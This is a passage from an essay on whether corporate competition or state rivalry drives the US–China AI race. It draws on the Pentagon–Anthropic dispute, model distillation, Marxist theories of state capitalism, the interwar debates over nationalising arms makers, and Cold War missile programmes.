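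The dispute is good evidence that a government can use competition among companies to weaken limits on how it uses AI. It is weaker evidence that rivalry with China drives the race, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a finished model and did not ask anyone to train the next one faster. Domestic politics also played a large part. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

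### AlphaGo as evidence of American power

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. Its developer, DeepMind, was a London lab owned by Google's parent company, but Chinese military researchers consistently linked AlphaGo's abilities to American state power, according to Xiao (2025), quoted in Patell and Guest.

Military planners have to consider what a rival government could do with a technology, even one developed by a company, because governments can buy what companies invent. Patell and Guest note that defence contractors make many American military systems. A foreign government may also overestimate how closely a company works with its home government, and respond to a link that doesn't exist.

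China's State Council released its AI plan in July 2017, about two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. A plan of that size probably took longer than two months to prepare, so the timing is only weak evidence that AlphaGo alarmed Chinese officials. Lee Sedol's defeat the year before could have had more influence.

The belief that American labs serve the state is more accurate now than it was then. Citing military contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close cooperation between the armed forces and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Chinese officials could conclude from the Anthropic dispute that an American lab can refuse its government's demands, but that the government will then punish it and turn to its competitors. Officials who prepare for the worst will probably give more weight to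 the punishment.

### How distillation helps rivals catch up

A company's launch can also help its foreign competitors directly, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers.

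On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts suit their sources, since American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want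 credit for their own research.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, connects the rivalry between companies to the rivalry between governments. American companies have to sell access to their models to make money, and Chinese developers can use that access to train their own. This shortens the American lead and gives the US government more reason to worry. A lab can protect its best model by keeping it private, but it then loses sales and leaves foreign governments less certain about what it has built.

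If the American official is right that distillation explains most of China's progress, this also weakens the common argument that American labs shouldn't slow down because China would race ahead. A developer that depends on a stronger model's answers can come close to that model but will find it hard to get far ahead. If the American labs paused, Chinese labs would catch up with the existing models and then lose an important source of progress. They could keep advancing at their old speed only if their own research mattered more than the official believes.

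### Is state rivalry a pretext, or are companies instruments?

If state rivalry is mostly a story that companies tell to avoid rules, we would expect companies to bring up China when they want something, and governments to avoid policies that would seriously harm their own companies. If states are instead using companies in a contest that would exist without them, we would expect governments to pay for the work, set its direction, and replace companies that disobeyed.

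| Observation | Fits the pretext reading? | Fits the instrument reading? |
|---|---|---|
| American developers cite China when they ask for fewer rules | Yes | Neutral |
| Private investors fund most American frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Washington limits chip sales to China at Nvidia's expense | No | Yes |
| The Chinese regulator tells companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip | No | Yes |
| The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic for refusing its terms | No | Yes |
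| Anthropic keeps its restrictions and raises $81 billion | Yes | No |

The idea that the AI race is a pretext explains much of the lobbying, but not why both governments accept losses to their own companies, as Washington does with its export controls.

The view that companies are instruments of the state fits China better than the United States. Besides the order about Nvidia's chip, Abiri cites Zhang's argument that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards core technologies such as AI. In the United States, Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but it remained one of the leading labs, and the government still needed it. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Anthropic's new Mythos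 model.

The United States and China might well compete over AI even without today's companies, since both governments want military and economic power, but the race would probably be slower. AlphaGo gave Chinese military researchers an early reason to worry, and the Pentagon says it is moving urgently to keep up with industry. The evidence fits a race in which American companies set the pace, while fear of China helps them avoid rules that might slow them down.

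The argument that AI companies are instruments of the government would be much stronger if Washington forced a lab to keep developing more capable models after the lab had decided to stop. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest, but it concerned access to a model Anthropic had already built.

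## Marxist theories of competition moving from companies to states

Around the start of the First World War, Marxists trying to explain why industrial countries armed against each other developed the idea that a government and its companies can merge into a single competitor. They later disagreed about the Soviet Union, which continued the arms race even though the state owned industry.

### Bukharin's path from firms to armies

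The Russian Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin's *Imperialism and World Economy* (mostly written in 1915, published in English in 1929) contains an early form of the displacement claim. Bukharin begins with the many separately owned firms of the mid-nineteenth century, which competed mainly on price and mainly within their own countries. Large firms absorbed small ones and raised money from many investors through joint-stock companies. These changes produced trusts, combinations of firms big enough to dominate an industry.

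Trusts were fewer than the old firms, but they competed more fiercely. A trust could charge high prices at home and use the profits to sell at a loss abroad, or cut a competitor off from credit and raw materials. Bukharin mentions American trusts that hired criminal gangs to damage railway tracks and blow up oil pipes.

Once one group controls a whole industry, competition inside that industry ends. Industries still compete with each other for profits until banks tie them together and the state joins them as a partner and large shareholder. Bukharin calls the result a "state capitalist trust", a national economy that acts in the world market much like one company. He admits that even the most advanced countries were only moving towards this, and that their economies were more loosely organised than an ordinary trust.

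At that point, Bukharin writes, competition shrinks to a minimum at home, "only to flare up in colossal proportions" between countries. The methods of competition also change, as governments use tariffs, loans and contracts reserved for national firms, all backed by their armies. When one state strengthens its forces, the others do the same.

Bukharin's evidence for the arms build-up is a table of military spending in eight countries from the 1870s or early 1880s to 1908. Spending per head rose in all eight. He also says that armed forces were taking an ever larger share of state budgets, but his figures support this only in part. The share rose from 38 to 48 percent in Britain, but stayed at about 28 percent in Germany and fell from 27 to 23 percent in Austria-Hungary. He objects that the German and Austrian figures leave out special appropriations. Even with those included, the table would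 show only that states were arming, not that business rivalry caused it.

Bukharin already makes most of the displacement claim, since he argues that competition between states has fewer rivals but the increased hostility between them more than outweighs that benefit. He does not need to assume that a state project alarms foreigners more than private firms do, because he thinks the national blocs already want the same markets and raw materials.

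In Bukharin's theory, however, capitalists still own most of the state capitalist trust, so it is not publicly owned in the usual sense. The government acts as their committee and fights abroad because they want profits. Bukharin expected socialist planning to end this rivalry, so his argument applies to a publicly owned AI lab only if a government with no interest in the lab's profits would have some other reason to race.

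He also rejects the idea that arms makers such as Krupp cause wars, calling it a "cheap assertion". He argues that conflict creates the demand for arms, just as competition causes low prices rather than the reverse. If he is right, a government that bought out its arms makers would change who profits from an arms race but would not remove the cause of the race.

### Kautsky's cartel of great powers

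Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German social democracy, also started from the growth of giant firms but reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Ultra-imperialism* (Kautsky, 1914), he noted that frantic competition had driven large companies to form cartels, which fix prices or divide up markets. He thought the great powers might do the same after the war and form "a federation of the strongest, who renounce their arms race".

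Kautsky thought the arms race was becoming too expensive for capitalists. Governments borrowed to pay for armies, navies and colonies, and they had to offer higher interest to get the loans. The price of a German 3 percent government bond fell from 89 in 1905 to 77 in mid-1914, and the price of its French equivalent fell from 99 to 83. The powers also had opponents in common, including colonised peoples who wanted independence and workers who resisted higher taxes. Kautsky argued that no capitalists except some arms makers needed the race to continue.

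The article appeared on September 11, 1914, about six weeks into the war. According to the editors of New Left Review, Kautsky was still confidently predicting that such a war was impossible in the weeks when it broke out. The published text, to which he had added some remarks on the war, is more cautious. In it, he calls a cartel of powers possible "from the purely economic standpoint" and warns that the arms race might speed up first. Jacobin's *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (2026) argues that the post-war order came to closely resemble the one he described.

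Lenin (1917), in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, thought the cartel Kautsky forecast could not last. When powers divide up markets and colonies, each gets a share that reflects its strength at the time, but their strength grows at different speeds. Lenin points out that half a century earlier, Germany had been insignificant beside Britain, and Japan beside Russia. A country that has grown stronger wants a new division, and the others don't want to give up what they hold. Lenin therefore saw any alliance among them as only a "truce" between wars.

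Bukharin adds that even equal states may fail to reach an agreement, because a state that expects to pull ahead has little reason to sign and no state can be sure that the others will keep their word. A merger of only some states wouldn't help either, because a united Europe would arm against America and Asia.

The decades after 1945 are hard to reconcile with Lenin's argument that uneven growth leads capitalist powers to war. West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain and the United States, yet the four countries did not fight one another. But they shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, and the other three relied on American protection. This arrangement is closer to Bukharin's union against an outsider than to Kautsky's federation of all the strongest powers.

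Both objections apply to a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI. The leader may prefer to keep its lead, and the follower may prefer to wait until it has more chips. Yet AI could give Kautsky's argument from cost more force than it had in 1914. Bukharin replied to that argument that workers bear most of the burden of war, so the ruling class can continue it. Rulers could not shift the harm from losing control of a superintelligence onto workers in the same way, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, states pause if the harm is great enough.

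### Cliff on the Soviet economy

After the 1917 revolution, the Soviet state came to own nearly all of the country's industry. It then put a huge share of output into heavy industry and arms while consumer goods stayed scarce. In the late 1940s, Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who worked in Britain, began to argue that the state did this because it was competing with the West.

In *State Capitalism in Russia*, Cliff first considers the Soviet economy in isolation from the rest of the world. In a market economy, a shortage of shoes raises their price, higher profits attract investment, and factories make more shoes. In the Soviet Union, the price might rise, but factories made more shoes only if the planners decided they should. Competition did not push factories to modernise, because they all had the same owner. The country worked like a single firm, and nothing inside it forced the planners to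 accumulate, which means investing output in more machinery instead of letting people consume it.

Cliff therefore looks abroad for the pressure, and finds it more in military competition than in trade. Soviet foreign trade in 1937 was worth only about a quarter of Russia's in 1913. To match foreign tanks and aircraft, the state needed steelworks and machine factories, which it paid for by holding down workers' consumption. The threat of military defeat made the Soviet state invest, much as the threat of being undersold makes a private company invest. Cliff concludes that the state treated its workers as a capitalist firm would, and calls the system state capitalism.

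Cliff's theory explains why a state without private shareholders would keep competing, which Bukharin's theory does not. If Cliff's theory is correct, a government that nationalises its companies also takes over their place in the competition.

### Mandel's General Motors

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel belonged to a different Trotskyist school, which saw the Soviet Union as a workers' state that bureaucrats had taken over. In a pamphlet against Cliff's ally Michael Kidron, Mandel (1969) imagined the workers of General Motors seizing the company and producing for their own needs, selling perhaps 1 percent of their output to outsiders. The capitalists around them might attack, or tempt workers away with a higher standard of living. The collective would therefore have to make weapons and keep improving them, and it could not let its other technology fall too far behind. This would be true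 whether the workers governed themselves or a gang of foremen had taken control.

Mandel still denies that the collective is capitalist, because it would have no slumps or mass layoffs and would not move money around in search of profit. But his example shows that he agrees with Cliff on the point that matters most for an arms race, which is that a publicly owned economy with hostile neighbours has to arm and keep up technically. They disagree about what to call such an economy and how far the outside pressure changes life inside it.

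Two decades later, Mandel (1990) argued in *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts* that competitive pressure had only a limited effect on the Soviet economy, which tolerated inefficiency that a private company could not survive. No Soviet arms factory had closed because its costs were higher than an American factory's. Managers nearly always gave in to wage demands. More than half of the country's chemical fertiliser was lost on the way to users, and critical economists thought the economy wasted 30 to 40 percent of its resources.

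Other Trotskyists attacked the logic of Cliff's theory. Fifth International's *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism* objects that Cliff calls the Soviet economy capitalist while admitting that nothing inside it gave rise to capitalism's basic law, the regulation of production by market exchange. Chris Harman, who defended Cliff, replied that Mandel's picture of Western capitalism was far too simple. Harman had a point at least about arms makers, since Western governments also keep expensive ones in business.

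Mandel's evidence is good on costs but much weaker on speed. A government can waste fertiliser and overpay for steel while pushing its weapons designers hard. Soviet weapons programmes are a better test of this than Soviet farms.

Mandel also asked Cliff's followers what would happen if they came to power in Britain alone. By their own theory, foreign pressure would make the new society state capitalist, and the revolution would have been in vain. Mandel thought it would be a society in transition, which would have to pay for its defence as well as for better living standards, and he did not expect one country to complete socialism by itself. The dispute therefore gives socialists little reason to hope that public ownership in one country can end competitive pressure. Public ownership can free a country's factories from competing with each other, but they still have to produce whatever the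 country needs to hold off its rivals.

The strength of that pressure depends on how far a country can safely fall behind. Mandel's collective can let its neighbours own more if it has enough weapons to deter an attack. A nationalised AI lab could also accept being behind, but only if its government believed that latecomers could catch up.

### Platforms and states in the US–China rivalry

In *State Platform Capitalism*, Rolf and Schindler (2025) apply this tradition to technology platforms, which are companies such as Google and Alibaba whose systems people and businesses depend on to trade and communicate. They argue that platforms and governments in both the United States and China increasingly need each other. A platform gives its home government influence over networks abroad. In return, it gets contracts, subsidies and protection against foreign regulators.

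The two sides compete to have other countries build on their "stack", the connected layers of chips, cables, data centres and software. Rolf and Schindler's argument here is close to Bukharin's. Companies from the same country may compete less with each other abroad, because a sale by one draws the customer into a system that benefits the rest. But the companies stay private, and the state works through them instead of absorbing them.

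In this account, platforms are central to AI because they have the money, data and computing power it needs. Google spent $45 billion on research and development in 2024, about five times the budget of the US National Science Foundation. A government that wants the best technology therefore has good reason to work with such companies. Rolf and Schindler point to President Trump's backing for Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build AI data centres, at a time when his administration was repealing AI safety rules and the Chinese developer DeepSeek faced bans on government use.

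They regard conflicts between platforms and their home governments as minor. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, after their book came out, was not minor, but other American labs were ready to supply the military, which fits the book's account.

Bukharin's prediction that rivalry between states would replace competition at home has held up poorly so far. Sinica Podcast's *China as a Platform State, with Angela Zhang and Alex Yang* describes Chinese industries, increasingly including AI, in which the dominant firms are private, margins are thin and competition is "savage". American labs also compete fiercely with each other. Lenin thought monopoly and free competition existed side by side, which fits AI better, because rivalry between states has grown alongside rivalry between companies.

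Kautsky has modern successors too. *A World Disjointed* discusses a school which holds that the world's capitalists now form one transnational class. On this view, China's factories and America's stock market are specialised parts of a single system rather than the resources of rival national elites. This fits reasonably well with America's permission for Nvidia to sell advanced chips in China, but not with the export controls on such chips, which cost Nvidia sales.

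Rolf and Schindler want people to control platforms democratically and run them as public infrastructure, which they think means rejecting governments' attempts to enlist the platforms against foreign rivals. They doubt that TikTok would behave more responsibly if an American billionaire owned it instead of a Chinese company. The same doubt applies to nationalising an AI lab to beat China, since the lab would still have the same reason to hurry.

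## Public ownership of arms makers between the world wars

Bukharin thought conflict between states created the demand for arms. Many liberals, pacifists and socialists thought instead that companies often stirred up conflict to sell weapons. If they were right, a government could calm an arms race by buying the companies out. In the 1930s the United States, Britain and France each considered doing so, and France went ahead.

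### The naval scare of 1909 and the Krupp affair

Critics of the British arms trade often pointed to Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. In May 1906 he told the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, that the German arms maker Krupp had begun a rapid, secret naval expansion. His factory was short of work at the time, according to *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* on the campaigning website Arming All Sides. In early 1909, fear of German shipbuilding grew into a public panic, and the government agreed to a large battleship programme. The Gisborne Times (1909) reported Mulliner's claim that he had persuaded cabinet ministers of the danger in interviews that February.

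The company certainly stood to gain. In July 1909 a member of parliament complained that it still had no orders for heavy gun mountings and that valuable machinery was idle (Hansard, 1909). But Mulliner exaggerated his own importance. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had told parliament in March that the Admiralty knew about Krupp's expansion by the winter of 1907–8.

Arming All Sides calls Mulliner's claims false and cites a later admission by Winston Churchill, who had resisted the battleship programme in cabinet. Historians who have since studied the Admiralty's intelligence judge the navy more favourably. From mid-1908 the Admiralty received reports that Germany was ordering ships ahead of schedule and stockpiling materials, and much of this was accurate. A state monopoly would have removed Mulliner's motive for spreading alarm, but the Admiralty would still have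 had its own reports. Similarly, when AI companies cite China in asking for lighter rules, their warnings can serve their interests and still be partly true.

Germany had its own scandal in 1913, when Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democratic member of parliament, accused Krupp of bribing officials for secret military documents. Courts later convicted a Krupp agent and several of his contacts. Liebknecht also revealed a letter in which another German arms company asked its representative in Paris to plant a newspaper story falsely claiming that the French army was about to buy many more machine guns. Such a story might have led the German army to order more. The letter is better evidence than the bribery that companies fuelled the arms race, because it shows a company trying to invent a foreign threat.

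### The League's six objections

After the First World War, such suspicions found their way into the founding treaty of the League of Nations. Article 8 of its Covenant called private arms manufacture "open to grave objections" and told the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its evil effects. In 1921 a League commission listed six objections to private arms makers:

1. They had stirred up war scares and urged their own countries to adopt warlike policies and buy more arms.
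2. They had tried to bribe officials at home and abroad.
3. They had spread false reports about other countries' military programmes.
4. They had tried to influence public opinion by controlling newspapers.
5. They had formed international rings that played one country off against another.
6. They had formed international trusts that raised the price of arms.

The commission did not say whether the objections were true. According to Hansard (1926), a British minister told parliament that the commission had merely set out complaints from various quarters "without expressing any opinion on their force".

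Bribery and high prices would be good reasons to dislike private arms makers even if neither affected how much governments armed. The other four objections describe ways companies could speed up an arms race.

### What the Nye Committee found

The US Senate investigated these charges more thoroughly than anyone had before. A committee under Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota questioned nearly two hundred witnesses between September 1934 and February 1936, according to the Boston Public Library.

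Some of the best evidence came from South America. After the First World War, Chile bought a considerable fleet from the British company Vickers, which alarmed its neighbours. The American company Electric Boat sold submarines to Peru, although its president had written that buying arms would not guarantee Peru victory and would tend to bring the conflict to a head. The Nye Committee (1936) also heard that a Vickers agent, after selling Peru a huge order of arms, boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much. When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, a vice-president of Electric Boat complained to Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the US State Department, because peace had slowed orders.

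Companies also tried to create alarm in the United States. While Congress was considering a naval bill worth $617 million, the president of a shipyard in Maine asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a discredited story about the threat from Japan.

The committee did not conclude that arms makers had started wars by themselves. Its evidence also shows officials siding with the companies, as when the War Department joined them in opposing an arms embargo. But governments could overrule the industry when they agreed with one another. The Washington conference of 1922 stopped a battleship race while private American yards still had valuable naval contracts.

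### Why the senators split over public ownership

All seven senators accepted the findings about the companies, but they split four to three over what to do. The majority, which included Nye, wanted the government to own enough factories to make all its warships, armour plate and shells, along with the army's gunpowder, rifles and machine guns. According to the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), they thought companies could easily evade regulation, and that any effective control of the companies' foreign dealings would amount to running the companies. Private shipbuilders had made profits of 25 to 37 percent on cruisers in 1927, and preliminary studies suggested that the Navy's own yards could build them for about $2 million less.

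The majority did not promise that public ownership would mean fewer weapons. It pointed out that for as little as $23.6 million, the Navy could expand its yards enough for "a considerable naval race." It left aircraft makers in private hands because aircraft and engine design was still developing rapidly. By that reasoning, the four senators would probably have left frontier AI labs in private hands too.

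The three senators in the minority feared that public ownership would encourage arming. People in towns with a government arms factory would press politicians to keep it at full production, whatever the country needed. Officials would also want to keep production high, because each gun costs more to make in a half-idle factory. And if private companies stopped making arms, the country would have no reserve in a war unless the government kept its own factories wastefully busy in peacetime. The minority therefore preferred strict control of private companies.

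The majority replied that the government already made half its warships and all its army rifles, and that no military official had complained of a surplus. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that also buys from private companies can cut their orders first when it needs less. If it made everything itself, it would have to close its own factories.

Congress did not adopt the majority's plan. The investigation had more influence on the neutrality laws, which restricted American arms sales to countries at war.

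### Why Britain rejected a state monopoly

A British Royal Commission heard many of the same arguments in 1935 and 1936. David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, supported a state monopoly. Other critics said arms makers created war scares to sell more weapons abroad, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014).

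The commission unanimously rejected a monopoly, mainly because an arms industry has to expand quickly in an emergency, which requires more machines and skilled workers than the country uses in peacetime. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) summarises how private companies provided this reserve. They kept some of it busy with foreign orders, and they could convert civilian factories, as car-engine makers were already doing to produce aircraft engines. A government that wanted complete control would have to take over much of civilian industry as well. The commission also feared that a monopoly would bring arms into politics, according to an advance report in The Times that Papers Past's *British Findings* relays.

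These are strong arguments about readiness for war, but not against the charge that private companies encourage arms races. If foreign orders keep British factories ready, British readiness depends on arming other countries, and some of their neighbours will want to arm in turn. To deal with abuses, the commission separately proposed limits on profits, a minister to supervise arms supply, and export licences backed by a certificate from the buying government.

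In May 1937 the British government accepted the commission's advice against a monopoly but refused to set up the new ministry it had proposed. The Spectator's *The Trade in Arms* (1937) remarked that ministers enthusiastically agreed whenever the commission advised against something, but always found good reasons not to do what it recommended.

### How France nationalised its arms makers

France went further under the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radical Party that won the 1936 election after promising to nationalise the war industries. A law of August 11 gave ministers until the following March to take over arms factories, and put the remaining companies under government licences and inspection. The statement introducing the law, quoted in the League of Nations' *National Control of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), presented nationalisation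 as an example that would encourage international regulation, without which it was "vain to hope for the armaments race to be stopped".

The air minister, Pierre Cot, also wanted to arm faster. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990) describes an industry of small, inefficient companies that had failed to modernise. Cot wanted to merge them so that France could build modern aircraft in large numbers, and he planned a fleet of 2,400 planes by June 1940.

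Cot combined about 80 percent of the industry that built aircraft bodies into national companies, in which the state held two-thirds of the shares. Most engine production stayed private. He kept two successful manufacturers, Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, in charge of two of the new companies. They would earn a percentage on every plane the companies built from their designs, so they still gained when the government ordered more aircraft. Cot later capped part of these payments. A new government office took over the promotion of aircraft exports.

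The local pressure that worried the American minority soon appeared in Toulouse. Workers there campaigned for a national company of their own, with support from the factory's owner and the finance minister, who represented the city in parliament. When Cot proposed merging it with another company to save money, the workers protested, the local chamber of commerce offered two million francs, and Cot gave up the plan. He also assigned extra workers to bombers to avoid layoffs. Public ownership gave towns and workers more influence over the industry, but they used it to protect jobs and did not manage to increase total production.

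### Ownership and the German threat

On September 7, 1936, less than four weeks after the nationalisation law, the French government adopted a four-year rearmament programme of 14 billion francs. Germany's actions explain this build-up much better than public ownership does. German troops had entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March, and on August 24 Germany had extended military service to two years. The French Senate lists a hearing on July 18, before the law passed, at which Cot compared the French and German air forces.

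Aircraft deliveries help separate the effect of ownership from that of the threat:

| Year | Planes delivered to the air force | Makers of aircraft bodies | Money for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 569 | Mostly private until the takeovers | Limited |
| 1937 | 418 | About 80 percent nationalised | Limited |
| 1939 | More than 2,000 | Still mostly nationalised | Much larger |

Aircraft deliveries fell by 27 percent in the first year of public ownership. That figure exaggerates the decline in output, because 226 of the planes delivered in 1937 were bombers, which took more work to build. Chapman cites a study that puts the fall in output at 11 percent. The takeovers caused some of the disruption, since managers had to list equipment, reorganise factories and reassign staff. But Chapman thinks the main obstacle was a lack of money. Georges Bonnet, finance minister from June 1937, held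 back funds already approved for aircraft. By the end of the year Germany was building planes six times as fast as France.

In January 1938 a senior French general warned Cot that Germany would crush the French air force within days if war came. The government finally committed large sums to aircraft in 1938 and 1939, and output rose steeply. Factory ownership had hardly changed, so public ownership cannot explain the increase by itself. It may still have helped. Chapman finds that the merged companies made it easier to distribute orders and modernise production once the money arrived.

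The French case counts against the hope that a government can stop an arms race by taking over its own arms makers. But it gives little support to the displacement claim, which would require Germany to have armed faster because France nationalised. Germany was already rearming and had its own reasons to continue, so the case doesn't show how a less hostile rival would have reacted. If Germany had not been arming, the French government might have used its new control to build fewer weapons.

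Britain faced the same threat as France but left its arms makers in private hands. It expanded aircraft production partly by enlisting car makers. In 1937 it spent a third of its defence budget on the air force, while France spent a sixth. Britain was therefore quicker to put money into air power, and France began to catch up only when its government was willing to pay for more planes.

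## Cold War weapons programmes under state control

The Cold War allows a longer comparison than the few years in which France's nationalised aircraft factories and Britain's mostly private ones faced the same threat. For about four decades, the United States bought its missiles and aircraft mainly from private companies, while the Soviet Union made comparable weapons in state-owned factories. If arms makers' profits had been the main cause of the race, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to take part except to keep up with American weapons. The role of profit is therefore hard to judge without knowing how closely each country reacted to the other.

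### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his arms-race model, country A has an amount of arms x and country B has an amount y. They change according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The expression dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so k is large if A reacts strongly to a threat. The term −ax is "fatigue", which slows A's buildup as its arms become a burden. The constant g is "grievance", which makes A arm even if B has no weapons. Steady pressure from A's own arms makers would enter the equation in the same place. In B's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

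If country A permanently adds one unit of arms, country B's arms settle l/b units higher, which in turn raises A's by k/a times that amount. The race is stable if ab > kl, because each round of reactions is then smaller than the last and both countries' arms settle at fixed levels. If kl > ab, each round is larger than the last and arms grow without limit.

For a small example with invented numbers, let a and b be 1 and let g and h be 10:

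| Strength of reaction (k and l) | Level at which each country's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 1.2 | None, because arms keep growing |

When k and l are 0.5, half of each country's arms exist only because the countries react to each other. If A nationalises its arms makers and this lowers g from 10 to 6, A's arms fall from 20 to about 14.7. B's also fall, to about 17.3, although nothing has changed inside B. Private companies in one country could therefore add to the arms of both, even if the other had no private companies. But if k and l are 1.2, arms keep growing even when nobody adds to g.

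Slow reactions can make an otherwise stable arms race unstable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that each government responds to past arms levels, because gathering intelligence, debating and building factories take time. They found that the longest delay that keeps the race stable is a third of what an earlier researcher calculated. In the example with k and l at 0.5, it is just over a year if the rates are yearly. With a longer delay, each country overshoots in turn, and the swings get bigger.

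### Testing the equations on military spending

Richardson tested his model on the spending of Europe's two main alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in that spending as support for the model. Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Richardson himself said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

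Later researchers used a more demanding test, checking whether one country's past spending helps to predict the other's. *Arms Race Modeling* applied this kind of test to twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers, and found that the two countries' spending was independent in most pairs. Even the American and Soviet figures give ambiguous results, which depend heavily on how researchers set up the equations (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009, *Determining Military Expenditures*). India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs with fairly consistent evidence of a race, but Smith reports that the pattern seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers.

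A country's military spending in one period usually predicts its spending in the next very well. This fits the idea that budgets follow domestic habits and interests, but doesn't prove it. The Soviet Union kept its real military spending secret, so researchers relied on CIA estimates. After the CIA produced new ones, RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets. It tried two methods, but neither gave results that could help choose an American strategy.

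Total budgets also hide some reactions. A government that moves money from bombers to missiles because its rival has built missiles is reacting, even if its total spending stays the same. RAND suggested modelling specific areas of the competition instead.

Close attention to a rival isn't enough to prove a race either. Gray made this argument about the two superpowers in an essay reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021).

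### Who owned the weapons programmes

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and each country built its own nuclear forces. The American government owned the two laboratories that designed its nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, and the University of California ran them under contract. Private companies built the missiles. For the Minuteman, which became the main American land-based missile, the Air Force gave the contract for each stage to a different company. The government paid for the work, set the requirements, and owned some of the factories its contractors used.

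The Soviet state owned the weapons industry, funded it, employed its workers and bought what it produced. Vitaly Katayev, a missile designer who became a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, describes the system in *A Memoir of the Missile Age*. Nine ministries controlled the institutes, the factories and the design bureaus, where chief designers led the development of new weapons.

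Governments drove the arms race on both sides, if the test is who paid for it. American missile builders had no private customers for intercontinental missiles, so they could speed up the race only by persuading the government to buy more weapons or buy them sooner.

### Where new weapons came from

Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, compared how the United States and the Soviet Union decided to develop new nuclear weapons. He found that the United States usually introduced new military technology first and the Soviet Union typically reacted. American ideas tended to start with scientists in laboratories and companies, who then won over military officers and politicians. In the Soviet Union, the push more often came from leaders who had seen what the Americans were doing.

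Missiles with several independently aimed warheads fit this pattern, since the United States began deploying them in 1970 and the Soviet Union in 1974. Intercontinental missiles fit it less well, because the Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, several months before the American Atlas did.

If Evangelista is right about the usual pattern, American private arms makers could have helped to start new rounds of the arms race that Soviet leaders then felt they had to join, even though the Soviet Union had no private arms makers. But many of the American scientists who promoted new weapons worked in government-owned laboratories, and those laboratories also competed.

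### Rivalry inside each government

Livermore opened in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller and his allies argued that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Four years later the Navy was planning Polaris, its first ballistic missile for submarines, and needed a warhead much lighter than existing ones. Teller promised one, and Livermore got the job. Neither laboratory had shareholders, but they competed for assignments, money and prestige.

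This rivalry between organisations of the same state suggests that a single national AI project might not end competition among a country's labs. The American government created a second laboratory because it thought competition would bring faster results. A government that feared a foreign AI project might do the same.

The American armed services also competed over missiles. In the mid-1950s the Army and the Air Force each developed a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles. Government engineers at an Army arsenal designed the Army's missile, Jupiter, while a private company, Douglas Aircraft, developed Thor for the Air Force. In 1956 the defence secretary gave the Air Force control of missiles with this range, which left Jupiter without an obvious purpose. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the Soviet threat led the United States to put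 both missiles into production, even though they duplicated each other.

Soviet missile designers competed at least as fiercely. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, describes a kind of market in which the state owned both buyers and sellers. Sergei Korolev, who had built the R-7, faced two ambitious rivals, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei. Each ran a design bureau whose future depended on large new projects. To win them, designers exaggerated what their weapons could do and promised unrealistic dates. They also pointed to American superiority in some field and insisted that only they could counter it. Officials who were afraid to offend a designer's powerful friends often approved several proposals for the same requirement.

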